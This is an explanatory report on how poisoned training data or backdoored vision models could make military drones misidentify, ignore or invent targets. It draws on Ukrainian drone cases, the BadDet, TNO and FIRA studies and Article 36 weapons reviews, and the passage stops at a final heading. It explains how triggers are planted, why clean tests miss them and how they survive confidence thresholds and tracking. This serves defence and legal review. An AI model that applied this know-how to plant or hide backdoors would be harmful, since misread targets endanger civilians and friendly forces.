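# Poisoned perception in military drones: how corrupted data or models could cause targets to be misidentified, and what weapons reviews can do about it

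## How does a drone recognise a target, and what is poisoning?

Many military drones now carry a camera and a small computer that runs a trained vision model, which is software that finds, classifies and follows objects using rules learned from example images rather than written by a programmer. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the training data, or the model itself, so that the model later makes errors the attacker wants. A drone with a poisoned model might mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one, or overlook an object that carries a certain mark. Computer scientists treat poisoning as a security problem, but it is also a legal one, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to examine new weapons in a weapons review, and ordinary tests may not reveal a deliberately hidden fault.

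Jamming explains much of the demand for such models. In a Reuters report of 29 November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder described a front in Ukraine where signal jammers routinely cut the connection between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish its flight without the connection can still reach its target, but nobody can correct it during that last stretch.

### From the lens to the strike

The camera produces many frames a second, each a grid of coloured or thermal pixels. Each frame goes to the detector, a trained model that draws boxes around objects and gives each object a class and a confidence score. The developer chooses a fixed list of classes beforehand. The Swedish firm Scaleout, for instance, lists a missile-launcher vehicle and a command vehicle among the target types for one of its test drones. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, so a typical output is "truck, 0.83" plus the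 coordinates of the box's corners.

A score of 0.83 does not guarantee that 83 of every 100 boxes with that score are right, and detectors can be wrong even at very high scores. The developer also sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards any box that scores below it. If a real vehicle scores 0.45, the later steps receive no record of it. The detector can only use labels from a fixed list, so an object of any other kind gets either no box or the label of something it resembles.

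Small drones often use detectors of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which produce boxes, classes and scores in a single pass and so can run on cheap hardware. Tom's Hardware, in *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Scaleout claims 30 frames a second on a small Nvidia board, in a drone flying at about 20 metres per second. The drone therefore moves about 70 centimetres between frames.

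A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames as one moving object. Tracking does not always require the software to classify that object. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the basic homing system of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. The system follows a high-contrast moving object that the operator has locked onto, without classifying it as, for example, an armoured vehicle. False labels in a training set would therefore have little effect on this system.

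Where the software does use classes, a wrong one can spread. Tom's Hardware mentions that a drone without a depth sensor can estimate range from the known size of an object:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

If the software estimates distance from a vehicle's real height and looks up that height by class, mislabelling the vehicle also makes the software misjudge its location. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle that appears 20 pixels tall is 150 metres away if its real height is 3 metres, but 100 metres away if its real height is 2 metres.

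The drone then applies an engagement rule, which is mostly ordinary software and settings that specify which classes it may attack, in what area, above what score and in what order of priority. Hostility isn't a visible feature like wheels, so developers have to approximate it through vehicle type, location or recognition signs. The rule uses the detector's output without checking it.

In the last step, a person may approve the attack, or the drone may attack without approval. The Ukrainian news agency UNN describes the two usual arrangements in *Without GPS and constant communication*. With a "man in the loop", a human takes part in the critical decision. With a "man on the loop", the system carries out stages of the task by itself while an operator watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

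### Where the detector's rules come from

To train a detector, people collect images, draw boxes around the objects in them and name each one. A program runs the detector on an image x, measures how far its output f_θ(x) is from the human label y (the "loss", L), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights", θ) to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole collection to make the average of L(f_θ(x), y) small. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if someone has labelled a lorry as a tank, training pushes the detector towards calling it a tank.

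Most developers start with a pre-trained model, one already trained on general data, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This saves work because edges, wheels and shadows look much the same in holiday photographs and reconnaissance footage. However, the developer also inherits whatever other people put into the pre-trained model. The specialised images can be computer-generated. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), said that one Russian drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

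Models are usually fine-tuned more than once, because seasons, camouflage and equipment change. CSIS describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that automates taking in new imagery, validating it, and retraining and redeploying the model, using only data from the user's own aircraft. Online learning updates a model while the drone is in use, with data from the drone's own sensors. According to Tom's Hardware, Scaleout's network lets devices train locally and share the resulting updates.

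A neural detector normally stores only the weights it learned in training, not the training images. Someone who takes a drone apart can therefore find its list of target classes without learning which images taught it those classes, or whether anyone had tampered with them. A common description, given to UNN by a military analyst, is that the drone compares the camera image with previously uploaded examples. This fits navigation, where a drone may well carry pictures of the terrain below its route, but is slightly misleading for target recognition.

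### Poisoning, and the faults that resemble it

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and a developer who tests the model will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to catch because it is a fault, planted by poisoning, that appears only in the presence of a trigger, a visible pattern or feature that activates it. Backdoors are possible because training exploits any regularity that lowers the loss. If a pattern in the images reliably accompanies a certain label, training adjusts the weights so that the pattern counts as evidence for that label, even if it has nothing to do with the object.

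Researchers describe a backdoor with two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model makes the error the attacker wanted. If the model makes that error on 180 of 200 images that contain the trigger, the rate is 90 per cent. Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary images without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since good clean performance lets the model pass its tests.

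Suppose a drone reports a friendly lorry as a hostile armoured vehicle. Poisoning is one explanation among several:

- Someone may have staged an evasion attack, which deceives a sound model at the time of use by changing what its sensor sees and not how it was trained. Paint, netting and decoys all belong here.
- An intruder may have hacked the flight computer and altered the engagement rule or the commands, in which case the detector may have labelled the lorry correctly and the drone attacked it anyway.
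- Or nobody did anything. The light was poor, the angle unusual, or the training set held too few lorries of that make. This is ordinary error.

Hacking, evasion and poisoning can overlap. An intruder who breaks into a computer and swaps the model's weights for corrupted ones has both hacked the computer and poisoned the model. A painted pattern may work as an evasion attack on one drone and as a trigger on another, and investigators can tell which only from the model's history. The wreckage can look the same in every case. But a poisoner has to reach the data or the model before the mission, perhaps months before, while someone staging an evasion attack needs only to know roughly what will be in the camera's view.

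Writers on drones use the word "marked" in two senses. In the first, an object carries a visible sign, which may be a friendly recognition sign, a protective emblem such as the red cross, or a trigger. In the second, an operator selects the object as a target on a screen, which changes the drone's memory but not the object. "Designated" is a clearer word for the second sense.

### How much the software decides in 2026

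The human role varied widely across four cases from 2025 and 2026. The accounts include no allegations of poisoning, but the cases show what a corrupted detector could do.

In the most common arrangement, a person chooses the target. Pavlov and Hunder interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said he could not have hit it without AI guidance. Such drones lock onto the image of a target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. The evidence for this strike is the pilot's own account. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon, dates it to November 2025 and adds that the link had been disrupted. Pavlov and Hunder give no date and do not say that the link failed.

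In the interview, Mex said that the guidance system has a trained "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he places his aim point imprecisely from two or three kilometres out, the system adjusts to the vehicle. So a trained model influences what the drone hits even when a human has designated the target.

Software played a larger part at Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, where a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer's sources (drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team), people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and near the end it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed that photographs from the investigation show its Jetson Orin computer, but the photographs are of two other drones that failed to explode. *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article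 by the Russian-language outlet Meduza, notes that they do not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The claims about missing antennas, absent radio signals and target types in the code all come from Ukrainian statements. These are consistent with one another, but nobody outside Ukraine has publicly checked them.

A recognition error does not seem to have caused the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia were also Molniyas, whose standard homing system does not classify objects, so an airframe's name does not reliably indicate what software it carries.

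The Russian V2U is reportedly more autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence, which Hubina (2025) quotes in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, says that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 held mobile-network modems, while those recovered in October and November held no communication system. The hardware is the strongest part of the evidence, though it also comes from Ukrainian examiners. Without a modem, no operator could have steered the drone, but it may have flown blind to a fixed point rather than chosen its own target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* infers only what the camera and computer could do if the models have been trained well.

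Other claims about the V2U are weaker. CSIS says that the drone "reportedly" runs the detector YOLOv5, but also that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd because YOLOv5 is built to assign classes. CSIS also describes a reported incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. It suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says that this is an inference. If it is correct, the V2U already uses painted markings to recognise objects in combat.

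The best-described case is a Swedish test in January 2026. A drone of the ALMA programme, a loitering munition by BAE Systems Bofors with software from Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that people set the limits of the mission, pressed the start button and kept a pilot on standby, who was not needed. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises independence from continuous radio links, but the link stayed up throughout the test, so it did not show how the drone behaves under real jamming. BAE's release on the event does not mention the strike, and the published details seem to come from the developer.

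### Where the human check falls

If the detector in each of these drones mistook a civilian lorry for a military one, the effects would differ. Mex chooses a tank while watching the video, so the error would not make him start an attack on the lorry. It could still pull the drone off its aim point late in the flight and onto something near the tank, perhaps after the link had gone. In the Zaporizhzhia arrangement, a person chose a place, and the error could turn the drone on any lorry there. With a V2U, if the Ukrainian account is right, this could happen anywhere along the search route. Every drone with a copy of the same model would share the fault.

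A supervisor "on the loop" helps only if there is time to intervene and a working link. According to Tom's Hardware, the ALMA drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished its whole mission in under 320 seconds. A pilot would therefore have about two minutes at most to notice if the top-ranked vehicle was the wrong one.

Approval also protects against only one kind of error. A person can stop an attack on a lorry that the software wrongly proposes as a target, but if the detector draws no box around a vehicle, the software proposes nothing for that person to review. Someone watching the raw video may still spot the vehicle, but someone who receives only a list of proposed targets will not.

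## How does poisoning make a drone misread or overlook an object?

During training, a detector learns to treat a feature that reliably appears with a label as evidence for that label, even if the label is wrong. It keeps this association in the field, where the feature can lead it to report the wrong class, miss an object or report an object that isn't there.

### Why training absorbs a false association

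Suppose a collection holds n clean examples and m corrupted ones. Training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity small:

average loss = [ Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over the n clean examples + Σ L(f_θ(x′), y′) over the m corrupted examples ] ÷ (n + m)

Here x′ is an altered image and y′ is the label the attacker wants. Both sums act on the same weights, and nothing in the formula identifies the labels in the second sum as false. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) uses a similar formula with an adjustable factor in front of each sum, because he assumes that the attacker runs the training and can decide how much the corrupted images count. An attacker who only slips images into a dataset can't set these factors.

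In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 images each show one vehicle. There are 500 tanks, 480 ordinary lorries, and 20 lorries that carry a certain sign and that somebody has falsely labelled "tank". Judging a vehicle by its shape gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. The table counts an error whenever a rule disagrees with the label, even if the label is false.

| Rule | Errors on 980 clean images | Errors on 20 corrupted images | Average error |
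|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by shape | 49 | 19 | 6.8% |
| Judge by shape, but call anything with the sign a tank | 49 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Call everything a tank | 480 | 0 | 48% |

Training favours the rule that makes an exception for the sign because that rule has the lowest average error. It is exactly as accurate as judging by shape alone on new images without the sign, but it always misidentifies a lorry with the sign.

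Training a real model means adjusting its weights in small steps rather than choosing from a list of rules. Suppose the model adds up evidence for "tank" on a logarithmic scale (log-odds), and a lorry's shape contributes −3, which alone gives a probability of about 0.05. The 20 corrupted images are labelled "tank", so they produce a high loss of about 3 per image, and training raises the weight on the sign to reduce it. Once that weight reaches 6, the total is +3, the probability of "tank" is about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05 per image.

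The clean images do not prevent this because the sign does not appear in them, so its weight does not affect their loss. If the collection also included 20 correctly labelled images of lorries with the same sign, they would reduce the weight, and the best probability the model could give for a lorry with the sign would be 0.5. A sign that is already common in correctly labelled data is therefore harder to corrupt than a rare one.

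The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes triggers as deliberately planted spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not in the world. Spurious correlations also arise by accident. If every tank in the training images stood on snow and every lorry on grass, the model could learn to treat snow as evidence of a tank.

Models often learn the planted link between a trigger and a label early. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the loss usually fell faster on corrupted images than on clean ones, because linking a trigger to a label is simpler than linking an object's varied appearance to its class. In some cases with BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, models took longer to learn the corrupted images, but the backdoor still worked well in the end.

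### Why ordinary tests can miss a backdoor

Large models usually have enough capacity to learn an extra rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one", one for ordinary inputs and one for inputs with the trigger. For a family of simple models, they prove that this is possible when the trigger affects features that ordinary data leave unused. In this setting, the backdoor depends on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share of the collection, so adding more clean images without the trigger does not remove it.

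However, Manoj and Blum show that backdoors are impossible in some learning problems. In others, a model with suitably limited weights cannot fit both the clean and corrupted examples, and the remaining training error can reveal the corruption. Their proofs concern two-class problems, which are much simpler than detecting many objects in one image.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the effect on clean performance exactly for a very small model, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. They find

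clean accuracy = accuracy without poisoning + O(π²)

where π is the share of one class that the attacker has corrupted. The notation O(π²) means that, for small π, the change shrinks at least as fast as the square of π. If π is 0.01, π² is only 0.0001. The attack success rate, by contrast, rises in direct proportion to π at first. Clean accuracy hardly moves because the corruption makes one class slightly easier to recognise and the other slightly harder, and the two changes cancel in the average.

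Seddik and Seddik also compare a model that learns its own features with one that only weighs fixed features. An attacker who corrupts 100 times fewer images needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same success rate against the fixed-feature model, but only about three times as strong against the feature-learning model. Modern detectors learn their own features, which is a reason to distrust safety estimates based on simpler models. However, the study did not measure this effect in detectors. Its theory assumes idealised data and a feature already aligned with the trigger, and its experiments used small standard image sets.

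In experiments on real detectors, too, poisoning only slightly reduced performance on clean images. The usual measure is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false boxes. In Shin's nine combinations of detector and attack, poisoning lowered this score by at most 1.2 points. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, found drops of at most 0.9 points across four detectors. Retraining the same model on slightly different data could plausibly produce a change of that size, so a developer would have little reason to suspect an attack.

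Broad degradation is easier to notice than a backdoor. Suppose someone labels 200 of the 500 lorries in the toy collection as tanks without adding any sign. Nothing in the images distinguishes the mislabelled lorries, so the model minimises its loss by giving every lorry a probability of about 0.4 for "tank". A little glare or an odd angle can then make the model classify an ordinary lorry as a tank. Since test images contain ordinary lorries, the damage appears in the test results. NIST, the US standards institute, made the same distinction in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks, which lists "availability poisoning" separately from "backdoor poisoning".

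Developers often set aside part of their image collection for testing. If that collection is poisoned, the lorries with the sign in the test portion are also labelled "tank", so errors caused by the backdoor count as correct answers.

### The four errors in BadDet

Most early research on backdoors concerned image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A detector can fail in more ways because it also decides where objects are and how many there are. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four kinds of induced error and tested them on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with everyday photographs. Its examples concern self-driving cars and security cameras. The military consequences in this table are adapted from those examples, and the experiments did not test them.

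| Induced error | What the detector does | Possible military consequence | Attack success rate in BadDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification near the trigger | Gives the wrong class to the object that carries the trigger | Friend taken for foe, or foe for friend | 59–88% |
| Misclassification across the image | Gives the wrong class to all objects in view because of one trigger | A whole convoy taken for hostile, or for harmless | 47–76% |
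| Disappearance | Draws no box around the object that carries the trigger | Marked object ignored | 55–80% |
| False detection | Draws a box where there is no such object | Phantom target | 95–98% |

Detectors usually report vehicle types, not hostility, so a friendly vehicle is mistaken for a foe when the detector assigns it a class on the target list. If the trigger affects only nearby objects, it has to be on the friendly vehicle, which the attacker normally does not control. Making a foe pass for a friend requires a trigger on the attacker's own vehicle, which is much easier to arrange.

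A drone acting alone would probably not attack an enemy tank if its detector labelled the tank a civilian lorry or drew no box around it. An operator reviewing the boxes could still spot the false label, but would have no box to review for a tank the detector missed. If the detector reports a target where there is none, the drone might waste its munition on bare ground or hit a house.

Chan and colleagues report that poisoning reduced performance on clean images by less than 10 per cent. The losses in the two later studies were below that limit. Chan and colleagues also tested whether the trigger hid objects just by covering part of them. It made fewer than 5 per cent of objects disappear when the detectors had not been poisoned, so covering cannot explain most of the failures.

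When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned detectors on clean images, attacks that caused false detections still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and those that made objects disappear succeeded 51 to 63 per cent of the time, but the success rates for both kinds of misclassification fell below 20 per cent. This is probably because a false detection depends only on the trigger, while misclassification also depends on how the model represents the original object, which fine-tuning changes.

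Later researchers often merge the two kinds of misclassification. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists only misclassification, disappearance and generation, its term for false detection. A single backdoor can also cause all three errors across an entire scene, as in the Detector Collapse attack described in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). This would be more disruptive than one wrong label, but also easier for anyone watching the video to notice.

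### When the true label survives

BadDet's success rates for misclassification may overstate the danger. A detector can draw two boxes around one object, each with a different class, and BadDet counts an attack as successful if the false class appears, even if the true class also appears. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the BadDet misclassification attack on three detectors and measured how often each class appeared. The false class appeared about 99 per cent of the time, but the detectors still reported the true class for 45 to 76 per cent of the objects with triggers.

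In a drone, the effect of this double answer would depend on the engagement rule. Suppose the detector draws two boxes around a friendly lorry, one labelled "lorry" and the other "tank". The correct box protects the lorry if the rule blocks an attack whenever the classes conflict, but not if the rule allows an attack on anything with a "tank" box. The same double answer would largely fail to hide an enemy tank, because the drone could still act on the "tank" box.

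Dunnett and colleagues then built a stronger attack that penalises the model during training whenever it confidently gives the true class to an object with a trigger. This reduced the share of objects that kept their true class to between 1.5 and 3.2 per cent. They treat disappearance as misclassification in which the false class is "background", which explains how a single method can produce both errors.

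Their attack requires control of the training process, not just some of the data. They argue that corrupted data alone does not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector, and found that adding much more of it still left failures. They were promoting their own method, so they had an interest in showing that the alternatives were weak. Still, counting the true labels that survive an attack is a fairer test of whether an object has been misread, and older success rates for misclassification are best treated as upper estimates.

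### Attacks that leave the labels correct

BadDet's attacks rely on false labels. The attacker changes a class, deletes a box or adds one, so the annotation no longer matches the picture. A person who compares the two can notice, for example, that an image shows three vehicles but the annotation lists only two. Checking a large collection this way takes patience, but no special knowledge of machine learning.

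A false association can also form when every label is correct. Detectors learn from the empty parts of an image as well as from the labelled boxes, because training pushes the confidence score towards zero wherever there is no object. A detector can therefore learn to treat a pattern that occurs mainly in empty areas as evidence that nothing is there, and one that occurs mainly on a single class of object as evidence of that class, even where the object is missing.

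Cheng and colleagues used both tendencies, altering images but leaving all the annotations unchanged. Across four detectors, their attacks made the detectors miss objects in 51 to 94 per cent of attempts and produced false detections in 92 to 99 per cent. With clean detectors, the same triggers led to missed objects in at most 7 per cent of attempts and false detections in below 1 per cent.

The network learned to associate the trigger with the background especially fast. On YOLOv3, the disappearance attack already had a high success rate after one pass through the training data, while false detection took somewhat longer. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because backgrounds such as sky, walls and calm water have simple textures, which a network can easily group with a simple trigger, while an object class involves more abstract features.

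The disappearance attack was less successful in other tests. Cheng and colleagues used a trigger of fixed size, but a sign on a vehicle grows in the picture as a drone approaches. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object, the attack succeeded in 32 to 38 per cent of cases. Both teams tested the Faster R-CNN detector, and the attack's success rate was 77 per cent in Cheng's study and 38 per cent in Dunnett's later one. A variant trained with triggers of random sizes succeeded in 55 to 80 per cent of cases.

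In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, correct-label attacks made detectors ignore objects or report ones that weren't there. The experiments did not include turning one class into another, though correct-label attacks that do this exist for image classifiers. Poisoned images with correct labels pass a check of the annotations, but the altered pixels remain in the images, where the tampering may still be visible.

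### From a wrong box to a wrong attack

The confidence threshold is the first point where the drone's software might discard a wrong answer. It works well against low-confidence errors, but the errors in BadDet mostly had high confidence scores. Average confidence was above 0.95 for false detections and above 0.86 for objects misclassified near a trigger. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore remove few of these errors but many correct detections with lower scores.

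Lowering the threshold doesn't help much with disappearance either. The objects that vanished in BadDet had average scores below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger. To recover most of them, a developer would need a threshold below 0.15, and at that level a detector usually produces many false alarms.

Tracking an object across several frames can correct a brief error but reinforce a persistent one. Suppose the software decides an object's class by majority vote over five frames. If an ordinary error occurs in 10 per cent of frames, and the frames err independently, the vote is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If a trigger causes the error in 90 per cent of frames, the same vote is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are not independent.

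Trackers also keep a record of objects that briefly vanish. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) examined trackers for self-driving cars. In one configuration, the detector had to miss an object for 60 consecutive frames before an attack was sure to remove it from the tracker's record. At 30 frames a second, that takes two seconds, in which the Swedish test drone would fly 40 metres at its reported speed. But an attack aimed at the tracker itself needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average.

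That study and *AdvSerial* (2026) both concerned evasion attacks rather than poisoning. *AdvSerial* tested how long an altered appearance could hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. On one older detector, the typical run of missed frames was about 11 and the longest about 29, both too short to outlast a 60-frame memory. A backdoor could last longer, because the model has learned to respond to the trigger and may keep doing so for as long as the trigger is clearly visible. At long range the trigger may be too small to have any effect, so a drone could begin by tracking a vehicle correctly and misread it only as it gets closer. Whether the tracker then keeps the old class or adopts the new one depends on how its developers wrote it.

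Fusion, which combines the output of several sensors, may help if the other sensors do not respond to the trigger. *BadFusion* (2024) tested backdoors on vehicle systems that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Backdoors designed for cameras alone were ineffective because fusion left only sparse and inconsistent traces of the trigger. However, an attack designed for fusion succeeded in resizing bounding boxes and in making objects disappear.

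The benefit of a second sensor also depends on the kind of error. A laser sensor can expose a phantom tank by showing that there is no solid object where the camera reports one. It is less useful for telling a friendly lorry from a hostile one of the same shape. The rule for combining the sensors matters too. If both must report a target before the drone attacks, a phantom seen only by the camera causes no attack, but a real tank that the camera overlooks escapes. If either sensor is enough, the drone can still find the overlooked tank, but it may also attack the phantom.

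## What have experiments on military and drone vision shown?

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs of everyday scenes. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to military drones. One used pictures of military vehicles, one used a simulated drone that learns in flight, one used footage from a real aircraft, and one tested a trigger seen at many sizes and angles. Poisoning worked well in some of these conditions, but the only test on military vehicles gave a weak result. Nobody combined the conditions in one experiment.

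### Military vehicles

The test on military vehicles comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a method for finding poisoned images, but the researchers first tested whether an attack would work on military detectors. They lacked a suitable military dataset, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from online images. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

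The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. They used a modified version of the BadDet attack in which one trigger changes the class of everything in view. They pasted a small patch into a chosen share of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They then tested each model on clean images and on images with the patch. The attack success rate was the share of patched test samples that the model misclassified as trucks.

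For clean performance they used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

precision = correct "truck" labels ÷ all "truck" labels the model gives

recall = correct "truck" labels ÷ all real trucks

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 trucks, and a model labels 160 vehicles as trucks, 96 of them correctly. Its recall is 96 per cent, but its precision is only 60 per cent, and its F1 score is about 74 per cent. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a model can't get a good score by labelling everything a truck.

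TNO trained models with patches of nine sizes. This table averages the nine results for each share of poisoned images, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Clean F1 score (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 81.5 (77.4–86.0) | 21.9 (17.3–28.9) |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 67.0 (62.0–75.1) | 42.6 (35.0–52.2) |
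| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 90.3 (87.9–92.2) | 7.6 (5.2–10.0) |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 83.3 (79.9–86.1) | 23.1 (17.3–39.4) |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 69.2 (64.6–76.7) | 42.7 (37.1–49.5) |

The highest attack success rate was 52.2 per cent, on YOLOv3 with 40 per cent of the training images poisoned. That model's clean F1 score was 71.5, compared with 94.2 for the unpoisoned model, so a developer who tested it on correctly labelled images would almost certainly notice the drop. TNO tried 20 per cent poisoning only on YOLOv10, where clean performance fell much less but the attack success rate never exceeded 10 per cent.

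So the attacker had to choose between an attack that mostly failed and one that ruined the model. The same kind of attack had worked much better in the original BadDet experiments, where it reached 48.5 per cent on one dataset and 75.7 per cent on another, using YOLOv3 at 30 per cent poisoning. TNO's best result with that detector and poisoning rate was 28.9 per cent.

### How much of the error did the trigger cause?

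Even these modest success rates may overstate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that the poisoned models also misidentified many vehicles as trucks in images without the patch, often at about the same rate as with it or at a higher rate. The models may have learned little about the patch and instead become too likely to report trucks, because their training data contained so many false "truck" labels.

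A fairer measure of a backdoor would subtract the errors that occur anyway:

effect of the trigger = rate of the false class with the trigger − rate of the same false class without it

TNO doesn't report how often each model called unpatched vehicles trucks. If a model did so for a hypothetical 45 per cent of unpatched vehicles and 52 per cent of patched ones, the trigger would account for only 7 percentage points. If the two rates were equal, as the study suggests they sometimes were, the trigger had no measurable effect.

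The averages in the table support the same conclusion. The success rate for both detectors was about 22 or 23 per cent at 30 per cent poisoning and about 43 per cent at 40 per cent. It depended strongly on the share of false labels and showed no clear relation to the size of the patch, which would probably have mattered more if the models had been reacting to the patch. One YOLOv10 model had a rate of 39.4 per cent while the other eight stayed at or below 24, but TNO gives only one score per combination, so this may be chance.

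This resembles the broad degradation that false labels cause when nothing in the images distinguishes the mislabelled vehicles. It is less clear why the model didn't learn to rely on the patch, since a rule that makes an exception for the patch would have fitted the data better. A later study, *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), suggests a possible reason. Its detector could not reliably pick up a very faint trigger added to everyday photographs, and instead linked many kinds of ordinary features to the false label. It then correctly classified only 40 to 60 per cent of the objects in clean images, while a model poisoned with a solid trigger stayed above 90 per cent.

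TNO's patch was slightly transparent but still clearly visible, so faintness may not fully explain the result. The small dataset could also have contributed. The two BadDet datasets were many times larger, which gave those detectors many more examples of the trigger against different backgrounds.

The results also don't show how many of the errors would matter in a war. Mistaking a civilian car for a military truck could lead to an unlawful attack, while mistaking a tank for a military truck usually wouldn't, though it could change which vehicle a drone attacks first. TNO reports a single success rate for all the objects together, so a reader can't tell how many civilian cars the models mistook for military vehicles.

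Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to this attack and that even a 17 per cent success rate could cause trouble in an operation. But they also call poisoning attacks on detectors underdeveloped, because someone could discover mislabelling on this scale by looking through the data or by testing the model on correctly labelled images. Their conclusion that the attacks are underdeveloped has better support. At ten seconds an image, one person could look through all of MilCivVeh in about four hours. That would not be practical with hundreds of thousands of images, and TNO assumes that developers don't inspect datasets of that size in full.

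Researchers have poisoned image classifiers with far fewer altered images and without changing the labels. TNO expects much greater risks if these methods also work on detectors. The correct-label attacks by Cheng and colleagues are a partial example of this, but they were tested only on everyday photographs.

### A drone that learns from what the enemy shows it

In TNO's attack, the attacker has to corrupt the training data before the developer uses it. Online learning could remove that requirement, because the drone collects training data in flight and the enemy can influence what the drone sees.

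*FIRA*, a paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, illustrates this with a drone that follows enemy tanks. The drone starts with a model that recognises tanks and keeps updating it with new images. The model labels these images itself and is then trained on its own labels. The enemy puts a pattern on its tanks, so the pattern appears repeatedly in images the model has labelled as tanks. After enough updates, the model relies on the pattern to recognise them. When the enemy removes the pattern, the drone loses the tank and hovers in place, where it is easy to shoot down or capture.

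This reverses the usual backdoor, since the error appears when the pattern is missing. For that to happen, the updates must both add the pattern as evidence for a tank and weaken the model's response to the tank's shape, or it would still recognise the tank without the pattern. The reported measurements don't show this. After poisoning, the target-following model still scored 100 per cent on clean images, and the attack success rate measures errors on images that contain the pattern. The tank story is better read as an illustration of the danger than as a description of the result.

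The experiments tested whether a drone could follow a target, avoid obstacles, recognise a location and land. The vision model was a small image classifier rather than a detector that draws boxes around objects. For each task, the team collected 600 to 1,000 frames in a flight simulator, trained the model on them, and then let the simulated drone fly and learn from batches of 32 new frames. The table shows the complete models before and after poisoning, for one of the four autopilot versions tested.

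| Task | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 100% → 100% | 6% → 96% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 98% → 93% | 3% → 61% |
| Recognising a location | 99% → 75% | 0% → 56% |
| Landing | 99% → 84% | 0% → 82% |

Unlike TNO, Huang and colleagues report how often the same errors occurred before poisoning. The rates were 6 per cent or less, so the attacks caused most of the errors. The target-following model combined a high success rate with no loss on clean images. But a score of exactly 100 per cent suggests that the simulated scenes were easy to tell apart, and a real battlefield would be much messier.

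Two of the other models lost 15 and 24 points of clean accuracy. In TNO's setting, losses like these would reveal the attack. They matter less to an attacker when the drone learns in flight, because the developer tests the model before take-off, while it is still sound, and nobody tests the updated model before it fails.

The obstacle task shows that a second sensor doesn't automatically prevent this. In that task, a distance sensor supplied the labels for the camera images. The attacker made sure a pattern was in view when the sensor reported a clear path, so the camera model learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a clear path. The distance readings were correct, but the software associated them with the wrong feature in the image.

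### What the figure of 95.8 per cent means

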